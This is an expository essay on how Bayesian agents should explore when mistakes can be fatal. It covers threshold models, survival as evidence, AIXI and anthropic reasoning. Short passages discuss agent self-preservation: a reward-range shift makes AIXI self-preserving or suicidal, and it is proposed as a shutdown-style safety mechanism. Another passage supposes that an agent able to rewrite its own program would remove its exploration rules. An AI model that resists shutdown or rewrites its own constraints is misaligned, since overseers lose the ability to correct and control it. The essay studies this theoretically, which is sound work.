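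The best plan is to go straight to 1/2 and stay there, not to advance gradually after each survival. Retreating never helps, because any position the agent has already survived is safe, so we need only consider plans that never step back. The agent is then alive at step $t$ only if the threshold lies beyond its current position $x_t$, which has probability $1-x_t$. Its expected reward for that step, before discounting, is $x_t(1-x_t)$. This is largest at $x_t = 1/2$ for every step, so the agent should be at 1/2 from the beginning. As Johari and Schmit point out, the answer does not depend on the discount factor. Half of the agents that follow this plan die on the first step, and its expected value is 1/4.

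An agent that reaches 1/2 alive learns that the threshold lies between 1/2 and 1, but this gives it no reason to go on. If it moves to 0.6, it survives with probability 0.8, so its expected reward is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, less than the 0.5 it already has. The original plan already accounted for this information, since the agent could only be at 1/2 if it had survived getting there. The next small step is also more dangerous. A move of 0.01 has a 1 per cent chance of killing the agent at the start but a 2 per cent chance at 1/2, because the interval that could contain the threshold is now half as long.

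In *Threatening Thresholds?*, Diekert (2015) reaches a similar conclusion for natural resources that collapse when overused, such as a reservoir that salt water can spoil. In his model, it is best to experiment in the first period or not at all. He compares the problem to walking towards a cliff in pitch darkness. Splitting the walk into several steps doesn't make it safer, and it delays the benefit of arriving.

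Diekert also finds that the more an agent already knows to be safe, the smaller the step it should take. In his worked example, utility is the square root of consumption and the threshold is again uniform between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, a planner that knows nothing above 0 to be safe should go to about 0.42, one that knows 0.2 to be safe should go to 0.40, and one that knows 0.3 to be safe should go to about 0.39. A planner that already knows more than about 0.385 to be safe should stay where it is, because it would risk more for a smaller gain.

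These results depend partly on the agent being equally dead however far it goes past the threshold. Diekert contrasts his model with one from 1991 in which firms add capacity without knowing how large their market is. There, overshooting by a lot costs much more than undershooting several times, so it is better to add capacity in small steps.

The fixed threshold also matters, because the agent faces the danger only once and, if it survives at 1/2, is safe there from then on. Johari and Schmit consider a second case, in which nature draws a new threshold at every step. The agent then faces the same risk each time, so patience makes it more careful. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best position under their formula is 1/11, or about 0.09, instead of 1/2.

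In many real systems, the agent's state also changes by chance. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) studies a resource whose reserves fluctuate randomly and which tips irreversibly if they fall below an unknown level. While reserves are above their historic minimum, the decision maker runs no immediate risk and learns nothing about where the tipping point is. Waiting for better information, as Arrow and Fisher would recommend, doesn't help here, because information comes only when reserves reach a new minimum, which is also when they might tip.

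### Warnings and delays

The best plan changes if the danger gives a warning before it is too late. Suppose that the agent in the dark always hears a harmless warning when it is within 0.1 of the threshold. It can now advance in steps of 0.1 and stop at the first warning. If it hears nothing, the threshold is more than 0.1 away, so the next step is safe. This agent never dies, and at a discount factor of 0.99 its expected value is about 0.44, compared with 0.25 for the best plan without warnings. Advancing in small steps was pointless without warnings, but now makes sense because the agent survives to use what it learns.

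Real warnings are less dependable. In a second model by Johari and Schmit, a customer who receives too many e-mails sometimes ignores one before unsubscribing. The company loses the reward for that step but learns that it has gone too far. Johari and Schmit computed the best plan for the case where overstepping drives the customer away half the time and the discount factor is 0.9. The company searches by something like bisection, moving up after a success and down after a warning, but it leaves part of the range unexplored. If the customer's threshold is 0.9, the company never gets close to it. Eventually, the risk of another attempt outweighs the benefit of a more precise answer, and the company settles on a constant number of e-mails.

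The reliability of the warning also affects how boldly the company should begin. If a warning nearly always comes first, the company should start above 1/2, since it can usually retreat. If warnings are rare and the company is patient, it should start below 1/2, because even a customer with a low threshold is worth a great deal over a long relationship. An unreliable warning can therefore make the best plan more cautious than it would be with no warning.

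Some ecosystems show statistical warning signs as they come under stress and approach a tipping point. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* models a warning system as an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches and a trigger value that sets off the alarm. According to the paper, managers have yet to apply such signals directly.

A delay between the mistake and its consequences has roughly the opposite effect to a warning, because it makes survival a weaker sign of safety. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, give the example of a skater on thin ice, who can turn back between the first crack and the moment the ice gives way. In their model, the planner doesn't notice the crack and knows only that the ice has held so far.

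They define the "legacy" of the past as the probability, given survival, that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe. Suppose the threshold is again uniform, an agent has moved quickly to 1/2, and the catastrophe follows a crossing after an average delay of ten years, with a constant chance of arriving at each moment. The legacy is 50 per cent right after the move, and if nothing happens it falls to 27 per cent after ten years and 5 per cent after thirty. Without a delay, it would have fallen to zero at once.

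The agent's best response to this legacy depends on whether retreating would help. Liski and Salanié find that if the damage is much the same wherever the agent stands when the catastrophe arrives, a higher legacy justifies more experimentation. The agent becomes fatalistic and takes what benefits it can before the catastrophe. If retreating would greatly reduce the damage, the agent may do best to pull back, wait until survival has made it more confident, and then advance again to at least its earlier position. Exploration can therefore stop and later resume, which never happens in the version without delays.

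In Guillouet and Martimort's model, passing an unknown threshold makes a catastrophe more likely from then on, but doesn't cause one directly. Here too, survival is good news, but it makes the decision maker more cautious, because the longer the decision maker survives, the more reason it has to believe that the threshold is still ahead and that there is still something to protect. A decision maker that is almost certain it has passed the threshold has no such reason for restraint and acts for the immediate reward.

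### An agent that stops exploring

An agent may also stop exploring when there is no danger. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, but there is a probability of 1/2 that it never gives a reward. Under the agent's prior, the probability that the second action already gives a reward at the first step is 1/4.

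Trying the second action once at the start is worth $0.25\times1+0.75\times0.9\times0.5$, or 0.5875, which is better than the 0.5 from never trying it. So a Bayes-optimal agent must explore early in its life. If it tries the action at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability it assigns to the action never giving a reward rises to 102/103. Even if the action gave a reward at once in all other cases, another attempt would be worth at most 0.455, which is less than 0.5, so the agent returns permanently to the first action. The same bound rules out another attempt after any failure from step 9 onwards.

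A failed attempt here loses the agent one step's reward but does not kill it, so it could have made many more attempts. It stops because it no longer expects to gain from them. If a failed attempt were fatal, the agent would never try the action. The probability that the action has started to yield a reward is 1/4 at the outset and rises with time, but it never reaches 1/2, so the certain reward of 0.5 is always better.

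*Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) proves that an agent choosing between an uncertain option and avoiding it for a known payoff will never try the option again once it starts avoiding it. The proof uses the Gittins index, which measures what an uncertain option is worth, including the value of what the agent would learn from it. The agent experiments as long as the index is above the known payoff and otherwise avoids the option. Avoiding produces no new observations, so the agent's beliefs and the index stay the same, and the agent keeps avoiding. It may therefore experiment forever, avoid the option from the start, or experiment for a while and then avoid it forever.

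The agent may therefore be wrong for the rest of its life. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) reaches a similar result for decision makers in linear environments with normally distributed uncertainty, such as a firm setting a price without knowing demand. With a fixed discount factor, they may never learn the truth, even if they experiment optimally and their model of the world has the right form. This is why Bayes-optimal agents can fail to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues point to AIXI, a theoretical agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior over all computable environments. AIXI may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, and given their own theorem about agents that never stop exploring, they think this seems reasonable. The decision is only as reasonable as the agent's beliefs, and a bad prior can make it stop too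 early or too late.

### Why the calculation is hard

The examples so far are small enough to solve by hand, but in general the number of hyper-states grows enormously with the length of the plan. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that a process with $|S|$ states, each of which can lead to every other, has $|S|^t$ reachable hyper-states at a horizon of $t$ steps. With five states and ten steps, there are nearly ten million.

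Designers therefore use shortcuts, but some of these go wrong when mistakes are fatal. One, which Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999, adds a bonus for information to each action's expected reward. For an action that doesn't currently look best, the bonus is the expected gain from learning its true value and then being free to choose. If the new action in the first example had a 45 per cent chance of being safe, its expected reward would be 0.45 and its bonus $0.45\times(1-0.5)=0.225$, for a total of 0.675. The agent would try it, although the safe action is worth 0.5 and the new one is really worth only 0.45. If failure wasted only a single step, the shortcut would be right, since trying would be worth about 0.72. When failure kills, the bonus includes the value of a free choice that the agent won't have. The agent survives to choose only if the new action succeeds, and the expected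 reward already counts that case.

Losing Thompson sampling is more serious. In a world without traps, with a prior that is an explicit list of Markov decision processes, it comes close to the Bayes-optimal reward over a long enough life. It also runs in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The agent can act as if each sample were true because the harm from its mistakes fades over time. In a world with traps, the harm can be permanent, so the agent can no longer safely trust each sample.

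When environments can contain traps, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, even if every environment on the agent's list of possibilities is deterministic. A polynomial-time method that worked in every case would also solve a large family of problems for which computer scientists believe no such method exists. Approximation doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty, because with $N$ environments on the list, the error that an efficient algorithm can guarantee is at least of order $1/N$. These results concern the worst case, so good methods may still exist where the environments have some helpful structure. But making Bayes-optimal behavior the goal for an agent with one life doesn't provide a method for achieving it.

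### Should exploration be a separate step?

Since exact planning is infeasible, designers often add an exploration step, a rule that sometimes makes the agent take an action just because it rarely does so. Decision theorists have another reason for such rules, which is that if an agent is certain it will never take some action, its beliefs about what would happen if it did can be arbitrarily wrong, and no experience will correct them. Estimates are also unreliable for actions the agent rarely takes, because it works out what follows from an action by dividing by the probability of taking it. If that probability is 0.01, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.1.

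The main argument against exploration steps is that they eventually prove fatal in a world with traps. They also make the agent inconsistent, because it maximises expected reward at every other step. By its own beliefs, it would do better without exploration steps, so an agent able to rewrite its own program would presumably remove them. On this view, an agent should explore only when it believes that the action will not lead to a trap and that what it learns will more than make up for the temporary loss of reward. A Bayes-optimal agent already does this, though it will also accept some risk of a trap if the reward is high enough.

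The Troll Bridge problem seems to support the same conclusion, but it is a weaker argument. A troll guards a bridge and blows it up only if the agent is crossing as an exploration step. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 for staying put, 1 for crossing safely, and 0 if the bridge explodes while it crosses. An agent that learns about the bridge only from its exploration steps concludes that crossing always makes the bridge explode, although a deliberate crossing would have been safe. But the troll prevents the agent from running a fair experiment, and someone could build a similar trap for almost any method of exploring. The agent's failure is therefore little evidence against exploration steps in particular.

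Defenders of exploration steps reply that methods such as Thompson sampling exist because the Bayes-optimal policy is too hard to compute, so it is no criticism that an agent with unlimited computing power would not need them. It is also unclear whether an agent would delete its exploration rule, since it has a reason to keep the rule if it can recognise that exploring is useful. A powerful agent could also do some of its exploring in simulation, by running simpler agents that face the same decision and learning from what happens to them. A few of the simulated agents would take the fatal action, and most of the others would benefit.

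The critics' position also depends on how often an agent can recognise a trap in advance. They argue that it usually can, once it understands something of how its world works. For example, small tests and calculations are enough to show that firing an entire nuclear arsenal would be dangerous. A hypothesis that some action leads to disaster, while everything else about the world looks normal, needs an extra law of nature that applies only to that action, so a prior that favours simple explanations will give the hypothesis a low probability.

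This is plausible for many dangers, but not all. For instance, physics might allow a process that could either save or destroy everything, and the only experiments that could show which would carry the same risk. The agent may then have no evidence to find beforehand, and must decide using the probabilities it already has.

Whether such a situation counts as a trap depends partly on how the agent describes its uncertainty. Suppose action A leads to Heaven with a probability of 70 per cent and to Hell otherwise, while action B leads to each with a probability of 50 per cent. If we treat this as one environment that involves chance, there is nothing to learn and A is the best action. If we treat it as a collection of deterministic environments, A is fatal in some of them, and we are back to the Heaven or Hell problem, where no algorithm can guarantee low regret. The Bayes-optimal agent chooses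 A under either description, because its decision depends only on the overall probabilities.

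## What can an agent learn about death without dying?

An agent cannot observe its own death, but its survival so far is evidence about the risks it has taken. It may also notice warnings and near misses, and it can watch what happens to others.

### Being alive as evidence

Suppose an action kills the agent with the same unknown probability $p$ each time. The agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It survives nine trials with probability $(1-p)^9$, so averaged over the prior its chance of surviving them is

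$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^9\,dp = \frac{1}{10}.$$

An agent is more likely to survive when the risk is low, so surviving shifts its belief towards low risks. Its estimate of the risk falls from 1/2 before the first trial to 1/11 after surviving nine. In general, the chance of surviving $n$ trials is $1/(n+1)$, and a survivor's estimate of the risk is $1/(n+2)$.

Most of a group dies gathering this evidence. Imagine a thousand agents, each with its own risk drawn from the uniform prior. On average, 500 die on the first trial and 167 on the second, and by the end of the ninth 900 are dead. The hundred survivors are right to estimate an average risk of 1/11, and about nine of them will die on the tenth trial. The average fell because most of the agents with high risks died, not because any agent's own risk changed. To reach an estimate of 1/100, an agent has to survive 98 trials, and only about ten of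 the thousand would.

How much an agent learns from surviving also depends on its prior. If it is certain from the start that the risk of death on each trial is exactly 1/2, it has one chance in 512 of surviving nine trials, and if it does, its estimate is still 1/2. McNamara, Green and Olsson (2006) make a similar point about animals in *Bayes' theorem and its applications in animal behaviour*. An animal whose prior probability that a place is free of predators is zero cannot learn that it is, however much evidence it gets.

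A survivor with a reasonable prior may still misjudge the risk in its own world. If every agent faces a 20 per cent risk of death on each trial, about 13 per cent survive nine trials, and all the survivors estimate the risk at 1/11, less than half its true value.

### Prey that learn only by surviving

Prey animals can often detect predators by smell or count how many they see. McNamara and colleagues note that an animal without such cues can still learn from its own survival, and that the longer it has lived, the lower its estimate of the danger should be. Welton, McNamara and Houston (2003) modelled such an animal in *Assessing predation risk*. In their model every attack is fatal, so the animal learns about the risk only by staying alive. They found that it should not usually behave as if its current estimate were the true risk. However, a very simple rule, keeping to the best constant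 level of activity, did well in their numerical examples. The optimal strategy had the largest advantage over it when the animal knew little about the risk and could learn about it with little loss and a worthwhile benefit.

A small example shows how both findings can hold. A feeding ground is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 20 per cent chance each day of killing the animal. The animal gets 1 unit of food for each day it feeds there and survives, or 0.3 for a day in its burrow. It estimates the average risk at 10 per cent a day. If that were the true risk, feeding for life would be worth only 0.08 at a discount factor of 0.99, on a scale where 1 unit a day forever is worth 1, and the animal should stay in its burrow. But feeding for life is worth 1 if the ground is harmless and 0.04 if it isn't, an average of 0.52, so the animal should feed. It should also keep feeding, because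 each day it survives makes the ground look safer, so a constant rule is optimal here.

Simple rules can also do well for a more general reason. If an animal learns only that it is still alive, then its observations up to any given time are the same in every future where it is alive at that time. It could therefore fix its whole schedule of feeding and hiding at birth, without ever updating its beliefs.

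The right amount of caution also depends on which error does more harm. According to *Should prey overestimate the risk of predation* (1994), when underestimating the risk does less harm than overestimating it, prey with imperfect information should behave as if the risk were lower than it is. In the opposite case, they should behave as if it were higher.

Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, fitted a model of this kind to the behaviour of 26 mice that found an unfamiliar object, but no predator, in a familiar arena. In the model, a mouse near the object believes that a predator might detect it, and its only evidence about this danger is that it hasn't been detected yet. All the mice began with cautious visits, keeping their tails behind them. The twelve "brave" ones soon moved on to longer, more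 confident visits. The model explains this change by a flexible prior, and in one example the estimated danger fell almost to zero after ten visits. Nine "timid" mice never became confident. In the model, their prior is high and inflexible, which keeps their visits so short that they gather little evidence about longer ones.

Shen and Dayan predict that even the timid mice would eventually become confident, but the experiment ended too soon to test this. They also could not tell whether these mice believed the danger was greater or were more averse to risk, because both explanations fitted the data.

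### Death as missing probability

AIXI, the Bayes-optimal agent with a prior over all computable environments, has a built-in way to represent the risk of death. Its hypotheses are programs that predict the next observation and reward. Some of these programs stop producing predictions at some point, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them on its list. As a result, the probabilities that it gives to everything it might observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die:

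$$L(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid h,a)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ is the action, and $\xi(e\mid h,a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $e$, a possible combination of observation and reward. If these probabilities add up to 0.97 over all $e$, the agent acts as if it had a 3 per cent chance of dying.

For every risky environment, there is a safe twin in which the same observations have the same relative probabilities but the agent cannot die. The two differ only in the chance of death, so nothing a living agent sees can be evidence for the risky one. Each time the agent survives a real risk, its belief shifts towards the safe twin. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent per step and the agent starts by giving both environments equal probability. After 459 steps, it favours the safe twin by about 100 to 1. In the risky environment, only about one agent in a hundred lives that long, and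 it still has a 1 per cent chance of dying at the next step.

Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero along the course of action it actually takes, even if that course is risky. An agent facing a constant risk of 1 per cent will almost certainly die before its estimate gets close to zero. The more useful result for such an agent is that, while it lives, the probability it assigns to the safe twin never falls relative to the probability it assigns to the true environment.

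The agent gains this confidence only about risks it has taken. In another example from the paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and the safe action gives it no evidence about jumping. It may therefore become sure that it will go on living while still believing that it could die if it jumped.

Whether the agent tries to avoid death depends on the range of its rewards, not just on its beliefs about death. Normally, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, because all policies gain equally. But if missing probability means death, the reward after death stays at 0 while all the others move. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] can therefore turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would have a reason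 to destroy itself once it became capable of it. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question the link between missing probability and death. A program that stops making predictions may have run out of things to predict, and they know of no strong argument that its stopping tends to coincide with the agent's death. They propose treating the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing that probability over possible futures and values each policy by the worst case.

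If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings give every policy the same value, because the worst future is a reward of 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. The readings differ in an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous". One action gives a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 2, but half of the remaining probability goes missing each time the agent takes the second action. The first reward has a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on.

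| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the first action | 1 | 1 |
| Always take the second action | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The pessimistic agent prefers the second policy because the worst future it considers still gives a reward of 1 at every step. It measures the worst case on the same scale as its other rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward never changes its choices. It therefore cannot become suicidal in the way that Martin and colleagues describe. This stability is a disadvantage if the missing probability actually means death, because the agent then counts on rewards it will never receive. Wyeth and Hutter also concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

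### Near misses and the deaths of others

Survival alone can only lower an agent's estimate of a fixed risk or leave it unchanged, but a near miss can raise the estimate. Suppose a robot works below a cliff from which rocks sometimes fall. It does not know how likely a rockfall is each day or how likely a rockfall is to destroy the robot, and it starts with a uniform prior for each probability. After thirty days without a rockfall, it estimates the daily probability of a rockfall at 1/32 and the probability that a rockfall would be fatal at 1/2, so its estimated daily risk of destruction is 1/64. If it has instead survived three rockfalls in those thirty days, the two estimates are 1/8 and 1/5, and the estimated daily risk is 1/40.

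The three near misses show that rocks fall often, but the robot's survival also suggests that a rockfall is less likely to be fatal. On balance, they make the slope look more dangerous. They would raise the robot's estimate of the risk much more if it already knew that nine rockfalls in ten are fatal. With that knowledge, its estimated daily risk would be about 11 per cent after the near misses, compared with 3 per cent if no rocks had fallen. Near misses can't help an agent learn about a danger that is always fatal, because such a danger produces none.

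An agent can learn about such a danger from whether others survive it. If the robot watches nine identical robots take the same risk once each, and all of them survive, its estimate of the chance of destruction falls to 1/11, just as if it had survived nine trials itself. If three of them are destroyed, its estimate is 4/11. The robot risks nothing in either case. However, the others must face the same risk as the observer, or one similar enough to support an inference.

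Animals also learn from one another to avoid predators. *Social learning about predators* discusses how such learning could help conservationists train endangered animals before releasing them. Some fears are innate, since a pair of black circles can frighten animals that have never met a predator.

An observer also has to know how its cases were selected. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) describes a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he could have found such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet.

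### Must survivors correct for having survived?

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that a similar bias affects humanity's estimates of natural catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. If one of these had wiped out humanity's ancestors, nobody would be here to record it. They conclude that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. For events that would certainly have destroyed humanity, they say we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on the historical record.

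In the main example, an eruption occurs in half of all periods and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each one. In a given period, there is a 50 per cent chance of no eruption and a 5 per cent chance of an eruption that life survives. Survivors therefore typically find eruptions in only 5/55, or 1/11, of past periods, while the true rate is 5.5 times as high.

Thomas accepts this arithmetic but objects that it uses a known rate to work out what survivors will see, whereas survivors need to work out the rate from what they have seen. An example with a million dangerous planets and a million quiet ones shows the difference. The chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 on a dangerous planet and 1/11 on a quiet one. On both kinds, life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, the expected numbers are as follows.

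| Chance of an eruption per period | Planets with life left | Planets with life left and exactly one past eruption |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,393 | 537 |
| 1/11 | 391,035 | 38,554 |

A record of one eruption in eleven periods is typical of survivors on dangerous planets, and is about four times as common among them as among survivors on quiet planets. But about 281 times as many quiet planets as dangerous ones still have survivors, so an observer who finds this record should favour the quiet kind by about 72 to 1. Someone who tosses a coin eleven times, sees one head, and wonders whether the chance of heads is 1/2 or 1/11 should favour 1/11 by the same odds. Thomas says that the argument for a correction neglects the base rate, because it uses how common the record is among survivors on each kind of planet but leaves out how many more quiet planets have survivors.

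The coin gives the same answer because both kinds of planet have the same chance, 1 in 10, of surviving one eruption. Once observers know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about the rate from the fact that life survived. If every eruption were fatal, their record would contain none, but a long record would still be good evidence that eruptions are rare. The same reasoning takes an agent from 1/2 to 1/11 after nine trials.

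Thomas imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety, to test whether it matters that survivors could only have observed their own survival. The Martian would have existed even if life on Earth had ended, so she has no survivorship bias to correct. She and a human with the same records have the same evidence about eruptions, except that each knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why that difference should affect their estimates, so if the Martian can trust the record, the human can too.

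The weakest point in this reply, as Thomas recognises, is its assumption about how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose someone first matches their beliefs to the known chances without knowing which of all the people who ever live they are. Learning that they are one particular person is then evidence for histories with fewer people, and so for early extinction. Thomas replies that people should match their beliefs to the chances when they already know who they are, as they ordinarily do. Otherwise, even the probability they give to a coin landing heads would depend on whether the toss affected how many people will exist.

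This dispute matters less for an artificial agent that is already running when it first takes a risk. It has a prior before its first trial and can update it after each one, so it needs no special correction for having survived. However, its designer must correct for survival if she uses only the surviving agents' estimates. Suppose she runs a thousand agents, each with a uniform prior over the risk, and every trial carries a 20 per cent risk of a fatal failure. After nine trials, about 134 agents are still running, and each estimates the risk at 1/11. She can get much closer to 20 per cent by also counting the agents that have stopped running.

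## How can a correct prior replace experience, and what does a wrong one do?

Before its first dangerous choice, an agent may have only its prior, with no survivals, near misses or deaths of others to learn from. Kosoy concludes from the twin environments of the Heaven or Hell problem that no agent can overcome the problem without some prior knowledge. How much that knowledge helps depends on whether the prior is correct, meaning that it matches how often each kind of environment occurs, or only gives the true environment some positive probability.

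### When including the truth is enough

Suppose an agent gives the true environment a probability of only one in a thousand, and each observation is twice as likely in that environment as in its only rival. After ten observations, the agent gives the true environment a probability slightly above one half. After seventeen, the probability is 99 per cent, so the bad prior has delayed the agent by only a few steps.

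If an agent can repair a mistake, the mistake only delays it. In the version of Heaven or Hell with a door out of Hell, even an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong direction loses only two steps. If the door is closed, the same agent learns the truth just as quickly but can no longer act on it.

Even when mistakes are repairable, the weaker standard is enough only under some conditions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a theorem that a Bayes-optimal agent ends up acting optimally in every ergodic Markov decision process if its horizon grows without limit, so that it cares about ever longer stretches of the future. If its horizon doesn't grow this way, it may stop exploring too early, as the agent with two actions did in an earlier section. Leike adds that the agent's prior must contain only ergodic environments. The agent therefore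 has to know that mistakes are repairable, because if it suspects a trap where there is none, it may never check.

### One fatal choice

Suppose action A is fatal in 10 per cent of environments and action B is fatal in the other 90 per cent. In each environment, the other action leads to Heaven. An agent with a correct prior takes A and survives with 90 per cent probability. It has learned nothing from experience, yet no agent could do better without further information.

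An agent with the reversed prior believes that B is safe in 90 per cent of environments, so it takes B and survives with a probability of 10 per cent. Its prior also gives both kinds of environment a positive probability, but this doesn't help, because the agent sees no evidence that could correct the prior before it chooses and has no decisions left afterwards. If a thousand agents start with the reversed prior, about a hundred survive. The survivors were 90 per cent sure that B was safe, and it was, so they have no reason to think their prior was bad.

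An inaccurate prior can still lead to the right choice. If A and B are the only options, an agent that thinks A has a 51 per cent chance of being safe makes the same choice as one that gives it the correct 90 per cent. The exact number matters more when the agent can also abstain. Suppose abstaining gives a reward of 0.85 at every step, compared with 1 in Heaven and 0 after death. Taking A has an expected reward of 0.9 per step, so an agent with a correct prior takes it. An agent that puts A's chance at 80 per cent abstains and loses 0.05 per step in expected reward.

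That loss is smaller than the error in the agent's belief, which is 0.1. In any choice between one risky action and one safe one, the agent chooses wrongly only if the safe reward lies between its estimate and the true probability, so its expected loss can't exceed the error in its estimate. A nearly correct prior is therefore nearly as good as a correct one. A prior that merely includes the truth doesn't limit the loss in this way, because its probabilities can be almost any distance from the right ones.

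### Twenty fatal choices

An agent's chance of survival falls with each risky choice it makes. If any mistake is fatal and the agent has a 90 per cent chance of being right about each of twenty independent choices, its chance of surviving them all is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. More than half of such agents die within seven choices. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving all twenty, an agent needs about a 99.5 per cent chance of being right about each one.

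The odds improve if the choices share a cause. In the extreme case, a single fact determines whether A is safe in all twenty choices. An agent that survives the first choice then knows that A is safe and can take it nineteen more times without risk. In an intermediate case, the choices come in four groups of five, each with its own cause, so only the first choice in each group is risky.

The shared cause can also be a matter of degree. Suppose that A is safe with some fixed probability $p$ on each occasion, that $p$ differs from world to world, and that its density is $9p^8$, which gives an average of 0.9. The chance of surviving all twenty choices is then

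$$\int_0^1 9p^8\,p^{20}\,dp = \frac{9}{29}.$$

In all four cases, the first choice has the same 90 per cent chance of being right.

| How the twenty choices are related | Chance of surviving all of them |
|---|---|
| Independent | 12% |
| Same unknown reliability $p$ each time | 31% |
| Four groups of five, one cause per group | 66% |
| One cause for all twenty | 90% |

A prior therefore has to be right about how the dangers of different actions are related, as well as how dangerous each action is. If the same engineer built twenty bridges and a robot treats their risks as unrelated, it will refuse to cross the second bridge even after the first has held. A robot that wrongly assumes the risks are related will cross the other nineteen because one bridge held.

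If each choice has a one in ten chance of being fatal, a shared cause makes a single agent more likely to survive twenty choices. But it also makes a designer who sends out twenty agents to make one choice each more likely to lose them all. The chance that all twenty die is one in $10^{20}$ if the outcomes are independent and one in ten if they share a single cause.

### No guarantee in any single environment

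The 90 per cent is an average over environments, and the agent lives in only one of them. If A is fatal in that environment, acting on its correct prior is certain to kill it. Similarly, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, but AIXI does not get the highest possible reward in every environment.

A bound on average regret limits the regret in individual environments, but only weakly. Kosoy notes that a bound on the average over $N$ equally likely environments implies a bound for each of them that is $N$ times as large. Any larger regret in one environment would push the average over the limit by itself. The example with A and B can be treated as ten equally likely environments, with A fatal in one of them. The average regret is 0.1, so the bound for each environment is 1, which is everything the agent could lose. With a million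 environments, an average regret of 0.001 is compatible with certain death in a thousand of them.

Pareto optimality is a weaker guarantee. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, every other policy is too, including one that walks off the first cliff it reaches. If a rival ever departs from a given policy, some computable environment gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that follows the policy at that point, and 0 forever to one that departs. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in all of them.

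### Whether there is a trap depends on the hypotheses

In an earlier section, an agent chose between two actions. Action A leads to Heaven with a probability of 70 per cent and action B with 50 per cent, and both otherwise lead to Hell. Whether the agent faces a trap depends on how we divide its uncertainty into hypotheses, and we can measure the effect of that division by the average regret.

For the Bayes-optimal policy, it is

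$$\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^*_\nu - V^*_\xi.$$

Here $w(\nu)$ is the prior probability of environment $\nu$, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value an agent can achieve if it knows it is in $\nu$. The second term, $V^*_\xi$, is the value of the Bayes-optimal policy, which depends only on $\xi$, the mixture of all the environments. A prior is learnable if some policy's average regret shrinks to zero as the discount factor approaches 1. No policy has lower average regret than the Bayes-optimal one, so a prior is learnable exactly when the difference above goes to zero.

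The same 70 and 50 per cent can come from chance in a single environment or from several environments in which each action's outcome is fixed.

| How the 70 and 50 per cent arise | Value if the agent knows its environment | Bayes-optimal value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment, chance decides | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fixed outcomes, B safe only where A is | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Fixed outcomes, A and B independent | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
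| Fixed outcomes, A or B always safe | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

In the first two cases, the agent goes to Hell 30 per cent of the time, but the prior is still learnable because knowing the environment would not have helped. In the other two, A is fatal in some environments where B would have been safe, and greater patience does not reduce the regret. Yet the agent takes A in all four cases and has the same chance of survival. Because it sees only one outcome, it cannot tell the four cases apart from experience. Even a large population could not do so if each agent made one choice in its own environment.

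Something similar could happen in physics. Suppose that quantum events look random, but an undiscovered deeper theory predicts each of them exactly. An agent that knows only quantum theory might then judge a gamble on a quantum event to be a sensible risk, while an agent that knows the deeper theory judges it to be suicide, and neither would have made an error of reasoning.

To choose well, the agent therefore needs a prior that gives the right overall probabilities for what would follow from each course of action. The prior does not also have to divide the world into hypotheses in the right way. However, the division affects which guarantees can be proved, so two theorists analysing the same agent may disagree about whether its environment is learnable.

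### A prior that locks the agent into one policy

AIXI's prior is a natural candidate for a correct prior that works everywhere, because it makes so few assumptions. It gives each computable environment $\nu$ a weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\nu$. An environment that needs ten more bits is therefore about a thousand times less likely. Program length depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, which is in effect a choice of programming language. But every choice gives every computable environment a positive probability, so the prior always includes the true environment if the world is computable.

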